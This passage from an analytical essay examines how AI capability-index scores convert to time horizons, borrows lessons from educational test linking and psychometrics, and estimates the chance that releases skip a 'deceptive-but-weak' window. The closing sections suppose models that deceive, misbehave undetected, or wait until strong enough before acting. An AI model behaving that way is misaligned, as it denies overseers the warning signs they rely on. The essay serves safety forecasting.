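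In May, METR reported only a lower limit of 16 hours at 50%, but it measured 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. The 80% prediction was therefore 0.8 doublings too high, whereas Epoch AI's misses in December were in the opposite direction.

But METR and Anthropic had tested different versions of the model. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR had access to an early version for a limited time in March, while the AECI score was for the version Anthropic launched on 7 April. A follow-up post, *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, argues that the difference between versions may explain the gap, since the UK's AI Security Institute had found the later one substantially better on some hacking tests. This is plausible, so the comparison neither confirms nor refutes the conversion.

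The prediction also changed when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 and recalculated the AECI from 11 evaluations instead of 25, which shifted every model's score slightly. The same regression then predicted 33.8 hours for Mythos Preview at 50% success and 4.6 hours at 80%.

Another commentator reached 87 hours by a longer chain of conversions. He took Anthropic's steepest estimate of its acceleration, about 4.3 times the old pace, and applied it to the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which gave 8.6 months of progress at the old pace. If horizons double every three months, that is nearly 2.9 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. But he also read the jump off Anthropic's chart as about 8 points, which he said would previously have taken roughly six months. Six months is two doublings, which gives 48 hours. The same jump therefore converts to 87 hours using Anthropic's slope,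 or 48 using the points on its chart.

He found support for a horizon above 40 hours in Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview reached the 40-hour mark on two of three research tasks. Three tasks are far too few to estimate a 50% success rate, and the hours for at least one of them were converted from a speed-up.

#### A check at 40 hours

The best evidence for the original formula came in November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's estimates with longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a 40-hour working week. The formula gives Astra 57 hours at its current ECI score of 169 and 36 hours at its earlier score of 166. Both figures are within about half a doubling of 40 hours, even though Ho and colleagues fitted the line a year earlier and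 these values are four doublings beyond most of their data.

The growth rates also fit. At 14 index points a year, Faisal's doubling time of 3.6 months works out to 4.2 points per doubling, close to the formula's 4.5. This evidence comes from one model and a loosely worded result, and the times for the longest tasks are estimates. But if the line had gone badly wrong, the error would have been visible by now, at least on programming tasks that a computer can check.

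### The same problem in educational testing

Schools have faced this problem for much longer because states and companies test pupils with different exams. Testing specialists distinguish several kinds of linking by how much the two tests have in common.

Equating is the strictest way to convert scores between tests. It applies to tests built to the same specification, with the same content and precision, such as this year's and last year's versions of an exam, and it makes their scores interchangeable. The conversion is the same in both directions and for every group of pupils, and no pupil should have a reason to prefer one version to the other.

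Calibration puts tests on a shared scale when they measure the same skill but differ in difficulty or precision. A ten-minute reading test and a two-hour one can share a scale, but the short test gives a noisier score, so it cannot replace the long one for decisions about a single pupil.

If the tests measure different things, projection is the only way to link their scores. It fits a regression to data from people who took both tests and uses it to predict one score from the other. The results depend on which score is being predicted, and they hold only for groups similar to the one that supplied the data.

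The conversion from ECI to time horizon is a projection, since one scale covers general ability and the other mostly programming. A developer could treat it as an equating by matching the averages and spreads of the two scales, which would give one line for converting in both directions. Under the assumptions used earlier, this would put the 40-hour threshold at an ECI of about 164, between the values from the two regressions, but it would wrongly suggest that the scores are interchangeable. The ECI itself is closer to a calibration, provided its benchmarks all measure the same underlying ability.

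The AI forecasts also show this dependence on the group. The February forecaster noticed that several OpenAI models had longer horizons than his line predicted and that Anthropic's had slightly shorter ones. In Epoch AI's December forecast, an Anthropic model did much better than predicted. A line fitted to Anthropic's models alone had an almost perfect R². A test developer would check whether a link holds separately for boys and girls or for different regions. The equivalent here would be to fit each company's models separately, or reasoning models separately from the rest, but 26 models are too few to split into useful groups.

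#### The 1999 report

In 1997 the US Congress asked whether existing state and commercial tests could be linked on a single scale, which might have made a proposed national test unnecessary. In 1999 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded that a single scale for the full range of tests was not feasible. It also rejected converting individual pupils' scores on those tests to the scale of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to samples of pupils across the country.

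The committee accepted that two particular tests might be linked under limited conditions, but the tests differed in content, format, precision and use, and each difference could distort a link. The stakes attached to the results also mattered. When schools are judged by one test and not another, teachers prepare pupils for the first, and scores on it rise without a matching rise on the second. AI developers face much the same incentive with well-known benchmarks.

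#### Mapping state standards onto NAEP

The narrower task of estimating where each state's "proficient" score falls on the NAEP scale proved workable, and the National Center for Education Statistics has published such estimates since 2007. Each state sets that score on its own test, much as each AI company words its own danger thresholds.

For the schools in a state that took part in NAEP, statisticians find the share of pupils who met the state's standard on the state's own test. They then find the NAEP score that the same share of pupils in those schools reached. If 70% of pupils passed the state test and 70% scored at least 205 on NAEP, the state's standard maps to 205. The method doesn't require converting individual pupils' scores. The Center publishes a standard error with each estimate. It also checks how well NAEP results reproduce the pass rates of individual schools, and flags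 mappings where the match is poor.

States defined "proficient" very differently. In 2009, most states set their proficiency standard for fourth-grade reading below the level that NAEP calls Basic, which is one step below NAEP's Proficient.

One could try the same method on AI models by finding the ECI score where the number of models above it equals the number that pass a given danger test. If 12 of 60 models pass, the threshold lies between the scores of the 12th- and 13th-ranked models. This would be useful for thresholds that some models have already crossed. But if no model has crossed a threshold, every score above the best existing model's fits equally well. This problem doesn't arise with state standards, because some pupils pass and some fail in every state.

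#### Which safeguards AI indices have

AI researchers follow some of this practice. Ho and colleagues tested their formula on models they had not used to fit it, and published their code. But they chose these at random, so they came from the same period and the same range of capability as the rest. Thresholds lie beyond that range, so fitting the line to older models and testing it on the newest would be more informative. The December and April forecasts in effect did this.

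Linking studies also rely on the same people taking both tests in comparable conditions, and evaluations of AI models often don't meet this requirement. Much of the data behind the ECI comes from outside sources that run models with different supporting software, and METR may test a different setting or version of a model from the one that has an ECI score. With Mythos Preview, a difference of a few weeks between versions was enough to invalidate the comparison.

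Another safeguard is to check that the tests linking different parts of a scale still measure the same thing. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, did this for a capability scale used to measure AI prices. Ten older benchmarks linked the scale's early and late parts. Zhu could check whether older and newer models of equal capability scored alike on nine of these benchmarks, and six failed in a way that suggests their questions had leaked into training data. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But in two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error, it also cut the estimated contribution of rising capability to the fall in prices by about half. A stable ranking is therefore not enough to validate a threshold's position, which depends on the distances between models.

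AI indices differ most from the NAEP mapping in the error they publish. Epoch AI and METR give intervals for models, but Ho and colleagues give no error for either of the two numbers in their formula, and companies give no intervals for where their thresholds fall. A developer could easily estimate such an interval by refitting the line to resampled models and recording where 40 hours falls on the index each time.

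Even with a good interval, the AI case would differ from the school one. The NAEP mapping describes whole states, where the errors in thousands of pupils' scores largely cancel. A developer has to decide whether one model has crossed a threshold, which is the kind of individual conversion the 1999 committee advised against.

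## Which conclusions need equal intervals

Anyone who converts a threshold into index points, or counts how many steps away it is, assumes that a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Gregory Lewis rejects this assumption in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026. He argues that we can use every current measure of AI to roughly rank two models, but not to tell how much better one is than the other.

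### Where the spacing of the index comes from

Lewis points out that the ECI's logistic curve, rather than the benchmark scores, decides how far apart the models are. Suppose three models score 50%, 88% and 98% on the same benchmark. The logistic curve, the similar curve based on the normal distribution, and a straight line all put the models in the same order but space them differently:

| Curve | From 50% to 88% | From 88% to 98% | Second step as a share of the first |
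|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as in the ECI | 1.99 | 1.90 | 95% |
| Normal | 1.17 | 0.88 | 75% |
| Straight line | 0.38 | 0.10 | 26% |

Each curve has its own unit, so only the last column is comparable across rows. The two steps are almost equal on the logistic curve, but on the straight line the first is nearly four times as large as the second.

The distortion in the index is milder, because a model near the top of one benchmark is usually in the middle range of another. Lewis accepts that a different curve would leave the overall picture much the same. Even the models' ranks correlate with their ECI values at about 0.97. But a different curve can change the relative size of individual steps, and this matters because a model passes over a window in a single step.

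Enough data near the ends of the curve would show which shape is right. Chess organisations switched their rating formula from the normal curve to the logistic one because weaker players beat stronger ones more often than the normal curve predicted. For AI, benchmark scores near 0% and 100% are too noisy to show which shape is right.

### What remains if benchmarks have different curves

The ECI also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and steepness, which may not hold. Truong and Koyejo note that AI models often answer the same way every time at temperature zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness. If each question has a fixed level of capability above which models get it right, a model's benchmark score is the share of questions below its level. The curve is then logistic only if the difficulty of the questions happens to follow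 one particular bell-shaped distribution. A benchmark with a group of easy questions and a group of hard ones would have a curve with a plateau in the middle.

If each benchmark can have its own rising curve, benchmark scores don't determine the distances between models. Suppose we replace every model's capability C with g(C), where g is any function that always increases, and redraw each benchmark's curve so that it gives the same score at g(C) as it used to give at C. Every predicted score stays the same, but the distances between models can change, and no benchmark result could show which distances are right. Only the order of the models is always the same on both scales.

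Mokken scaling, a form of item response theory from 1971, aims only for an order, not equal intervals. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, mention it as one of several theories of capability that AI evaluators could adopt. They argue that evaluators should state which theory they use, because the same benchmark results can support different conclusions under different theories.

Even ranking requires assumptions. In Mokken's method, each item's curve must rise with ability, and no two curves may cross. The ECI's curves cross. A model at 140 should score higher on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score higher on ARC-AGI, so neither benchmark is harder for every model. The curves for a test of deception and a test of the ability to do irreversible harm could cross in the same way.

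The order of the models can also be unclear. The forum post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* describes two models' results on FrontierMath, which groups problems into tiers of difficulty. One model solves about 40% of the problems in the first three tiers and 20% in the fourth, while the other solves 60% and 5%. Which one is better at mathematics depends on how much weight the hardest problems get.

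### Hours as a measure of capability

The same post is less critical of time horizons, because an hour is a real unit, unlike a percentage on a mixed set of questions. Lewis replies that hours may still be a poor measure of capability, because measured in hours, the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is a larger advance than everything before it.

The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, and at 80% success the update was only about 40% as large as everything before it. But the problem does not depend on that estimate, because if a quantity keeps doubling, any period slightly longer than one doubling adds more than all the time before it. Lewis calculates that, measured in hours, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

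Lewis suggests that doublings might be a better unit than hours because the time people need for a task seems to rise exponentially as the task gets harder for them. A mathematics student might need weeks to learn enough to answer a question that a doctoral student answers in an hour, but few people would call the doctoral student a hundred times as able. In studies of how long people take to answer test questions, a given difference in ability similarly multiplies the time by a constant factor. If this explanation is right, steady growth in a model's ability would appear as exponential growth in its horizon. Lewis admits that accepting it is partly a matter of taste.

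A threshold that is about task length itself doesn't need equal intervals. A developer worried about week-long projects needs to know whether a model's time horizon has reached 40 hours, not whether the last doubling was a large or small gain in capability. The difficulty starts when someone uses hours to measure something else, such as the ability to deceive.

### The same dispute in psychology

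Psychologists have argued about equal intervals for much longer. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, accuses the researchers who build mental tests of assuming that abilities are quantities without checking. A good statistical fit does not reassure him, because test makers usually discard the questions that fit badly. He argues that they could make a test fit any model by discarding enough questions.

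Michell's most striking argument is that the distances in item response theory come from what the theory treats as error. If researchers could remove every influence on the results except ability, each person would answer every question up to some difficulty correctly and get all the harder ones wrong. This pattern, called a Guttman scale, puts people in order but contains no information about the distances between them. Better testing conditions would therefore make the distances disappear. Michell compares this to an astronomer who sees planets around a star through a haze, loses sight of them when the haze clears, and concludes that the haze produced them.

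Lewis suggests a possible answer to this. A question with a sharp cut-off shows only whether a model is above or below it, whereas a success rate of 70% on a more gradual question shows roughly how far above the model is. The distances might then be lost simply because sharp questions give less information. But this explanation holds only if the variation in success comes from ability. Jo and Wilson point out that AI models' errors depend systematically on a question's wording, the settings and the surrounding text, while theories designed for people treat errors as random.

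Michell also describes a proper test for an interval scale, which compares a stronger test-taker on a harder task with a weaker one on an easier task. These comparisons are informative because the result depends on whether the gap in ability is larger than the gap in difficulty. If success depends only on ability minus difficulty, the comparisons must agree with one another. For example, suppose model A does at least as well on task 2 as model B does on task 1, and B does at least as well on task 3 as model C does on task 2. Then A must do at least as well on task 3 as C does on task 1. This rule is called double cancellation, and repeated violations of it would count against an interval scale of this kind.

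*Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (Borsboom and Mellenbergh, 2004) answered an earlier version of Michell's critique. It argues that an ability could be a real quantity and still break the rule, because some questions may separate strong from weak test-takers more sharply than others. Borsboom and Mellenbergh also say that researchers do test the assumption of quantity, though only together with other assumptions, such as the shape of the curve and the existence of a single ability. They add that researchers often reject models that fit badly, and that no science tests its hypotheses one at a time. Michell replied in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* that his charge was against psychometricians, not their models, and that Borsboom and Mellenbergh had misunderstood the philosophy they relied on.

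Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right that testing assumptions together is normal. But for the ECI, a good fit would be evidence for equal intervals over the alternatives only if scales with different spacing fit worse.

### The Rasch model's stricter conditions

The Rasch model, which gives every item the same slope, gets closer to an interval scale. Truong and Koyejo explain that under this model, the number of correct answers contains all the information about a test-taker's ability, and a comparison between two test-takers comes out the same whichever items they take. An AI model one unit ahead of another has about 2.7 times the odds of success on every item.

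A step on the ECI changes the odds of success by different factors on different benchmarks. Ten points multiply the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI, because the two benchmarks have different slopes. Time horizons come closer to having equal steps if all models share one slope, which METR found gave the best predictions of held-out results. Each doubling of the time horizon then multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, about 1.75 with GPT-5's slope.

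Followers of Rasch would drop benchmarks whose slopes do not match the others, because they think those benchmarks measure something different. Most other test designers would keep them and let the slopes vary, as Epoch AI does. Dropping them would be risky for an index meant to locate dangers, because they might include a hacking or deception test.

Even if the data fit a Rasch model perfectly, the resulting scale might not support comparisons between steps. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) accepts that fitting a Rasch model does not automatically produce the kind of scale Michell wants, though it maintains that a Rasch model could do so in principle. Lewis adds that a Rasch version of the ECI would have equal intervals only in the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and those odds might relate unevenly to whatever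 people want to know about the model.

### How much the replies establish

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear but says that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. That description is fair, but the exception covers most of what matters for danger thresholds. For example, five more points might add very little to a model's ability to deceive at an ECI of 150 and a great deal at 165.

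A second reply is based on an experiment in which Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. They compared the two using ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to nine-tenths of the data and predicts the rest. The S-shaped curve had an R² of 0.864 and the straight line 0.868, and predictions from both were typically off by about 10 percentage points. The choice of curve therefore hardly affects how accurate the predictions are. But the comparison doesn't test whether both curves put the models the same distance apart. If Lewis's objection is right, two curves can fit equally well and still imply different distances.

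The index also predicts scores and time horizons that Ho and colleagues held out for testing. The score predictions do not show that its intervals are equal, because a rescaled index, with its curves redrawn to match, would predict the scores equally well. The link with time horizons is better evidence. The index plots as a straight line against the logarithm of the horizon, and that line would have bent if one scale were stretched relative to the other. Both scales could still be stretched in the same places, as Lewis suspects happened in 2024.

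Early thermometers had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol do not expand at the same rate at every temperature, so thermometers that were set to agree at certain temperatures disagreed at the temperatures in between. Physicists eventually developed a theory of heat that favoured one scale, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of capability.

Still, people often know which of two gaps is larger, as well as the order. Lewis's example is that the United States is much further from North Korea in democracy than from Iceland, even though nobody has a proper unit of democracy. Similarly, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was clearly larger than the one from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, and no reasonable choice of curve would reverse that.

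### What depends only on order

Whether a particular pair of models passed over the deceptive-but-weak window is a question about order. Call the capabilities of the two models C₁ and C₂, and the lower and upper edges of the window L and U. The step passed over the window if

C₁ < L < U < C₂

Any increasing rescaling keeps these four values in the same order, so the answer is the same in index points, in hours or in any other increasing rescaling of them. Evaluators could also answer the question without an index, by finding that the first model could not make a serious attempt at deception and that the second could do irreversible harm.

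A forecast needs equal intervals because it compares distances in different parts of the scale. Suppose a model has an ECI of 150 and a horizon of 3 hours, and the horizon doubles every 5 points. Its successor has an ECI of 170 and a horizon of 48 hours, and the window runs from 175 to 185, or 96 to 384 hours. In index points, the last step was 20 and the window is 10 wide, so another step of the same size could pass over the window. In hours, the last step was 45 and the window is 288 wide, so another step of the same size could not.

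Past releases are a reason to use points in this example, since record-holders have gained points at a fairly steady rate since late 2024 while their gains in hours have kept growing. A forecaster can therefore use any scale on which future steps will resemble past ones and both edges of the window have known positions, without knowing the true spacing of capability. Forecasters can test the first condition against release records. The second is harder to meet, because nobody has located either edge on the index. A forecaster therefore has to take the window's width from elsewhere, and that width is right only if a point means the same thing in both places.

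### The chance of passing over the window

If the steps and the window's width are on one scale, the chance of passing over the window follows from a short calculation. Suppose successive models are always S points apart and the window is W points wide, with its lower edge equally likely to be anywhere. Let x be the distance from the last model below the window up to the lower edge, so that x is equally likely to be any value from 0 to S. The next model is S points above the last one, and it clears the whole window if x + W is less than S. This happens when x is less than S − W, so

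chance that no model lands inside = max(0, 1 − W/S)

The chance is zero if the window is at least as wide as the step.

As an illustration, take a 20-point step and a window three doublings of the time horizon wide, for instance from 5 hours to 40. Nobody has measured the window's real width. A 20-point step is about the size of Meta's step from Llama 4 Maverick to Muse Spark. The width in points depends on how many ECI points make a doubling:

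| Points per doubling | Width of the window | Chance that no model lands inside |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 points | 40% |
| 5 | 15 points | 25% |
| 7 | 21 points | 0% |

The first two rates are close to those in the published data. The third would apply if horizons doubled only every six months while the index kept rising by 14 points a year. Each extra point per doubling lowers the chance by 15 percentage points, so a modest error in the conversion can reduce the estimated risk from substantial to zero.

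#### Uneven steps

Real steps vary in size, and the formula then becomes

chance that no model lands inside = E[max(S − W, 0)] / E[S]

where E means the average over all steps. The top of the fraction is the average length, within a step, where the lower edge could lie without the next model landing in the window. The bottom is the average length of a step.

If the average step stays the same, uneven steps can only raise the chance. A step larger than the window adds its full excess to the numerator, while a smaller step adds zero rather than a negative amount. The table compares equal steps of 20 points with two other patterns that have the same average. In one, steps of 10 and 30 points are equally common. In the other, models fall at random points along the scale, which produces many small steps and a few very large ones.

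| Width of the window | All steps 20 points | Steps of 10 and 30 | Random steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 40% | 45% | 55% |
| 15 points | 25% | 37.5% | 47% |
| 21 points | 0% | 22.5% | 35% |

The effect also appears in the actual record. The 17 steps between record-holders from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 averaged 2.1 points. If every step had been that size, any 3-point window in that range would have contained at least one model. But o1-mini and o1 each raised the record by more than 6 points, and because of those two steps alone, a 3-point window placed at random in the range has at least an 18% chance of containing no model. Some of this unevenness may be measurement error.

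The formula could still be too optimistic, because it assumes that the window's position is unrelated to where the large steps occur. New training methods can produce unusually large steps, as they did with the first reasoning models. If such methods also tend to give models new abilities to deceive or do harm, the window is more likely to fall within a large step than if it were placed at random.

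#### Recognising a model inside the window

Even if a model is in the window, its score may not be precise enough to show it. Claude Fable 5's 90% interval in September 2026 was 6.5 points wide, while a window one doubling wide would be only 4 or 5 points. If the window were 4.5 points wide and centred on the model's estimated score, the model would still have about a one in four chance of being outside it, assuming normally distributed errors.

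Wider windows reduce this problem, but their edges are uncertain too. Under the assumptions used earlier, converting a 40-hour threshold to the index gave a range of 160 to 174, which is wider than the 12-point window in the tables. An error that moves both edges together can make it harder to tell which models are inside the window, but it doesn't change the chance of passing over the window because the width stays the same.

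A model inside the window may also behave well, or misbehave without anyone noticing. Suppose a model in the 15-point window has a 50% chance of misbehaving in a way that people detect. With equal 20-point steps, a model lands inside 75% of the time, so the chance of a warning is 37.5%. Smaller steps that guaranteed exactly one model inside would raise this to 50%. Keeping the 20-point steps but increasing the chance of detected misbehavior to 75% would raise the chance of a warning to about 56%.

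If steps were as small as those between recent record-holders, about seven models would fall within a 15-point window. If each had an independent 20% chance of giving a warning, the chance of at least one warning would be 79%. But those chances may not be independent, because developers train their models in similar ways and several of the seven might come from the same company. If all seven learned to wait until they were strong enough, the later models would give no more warning than the first.
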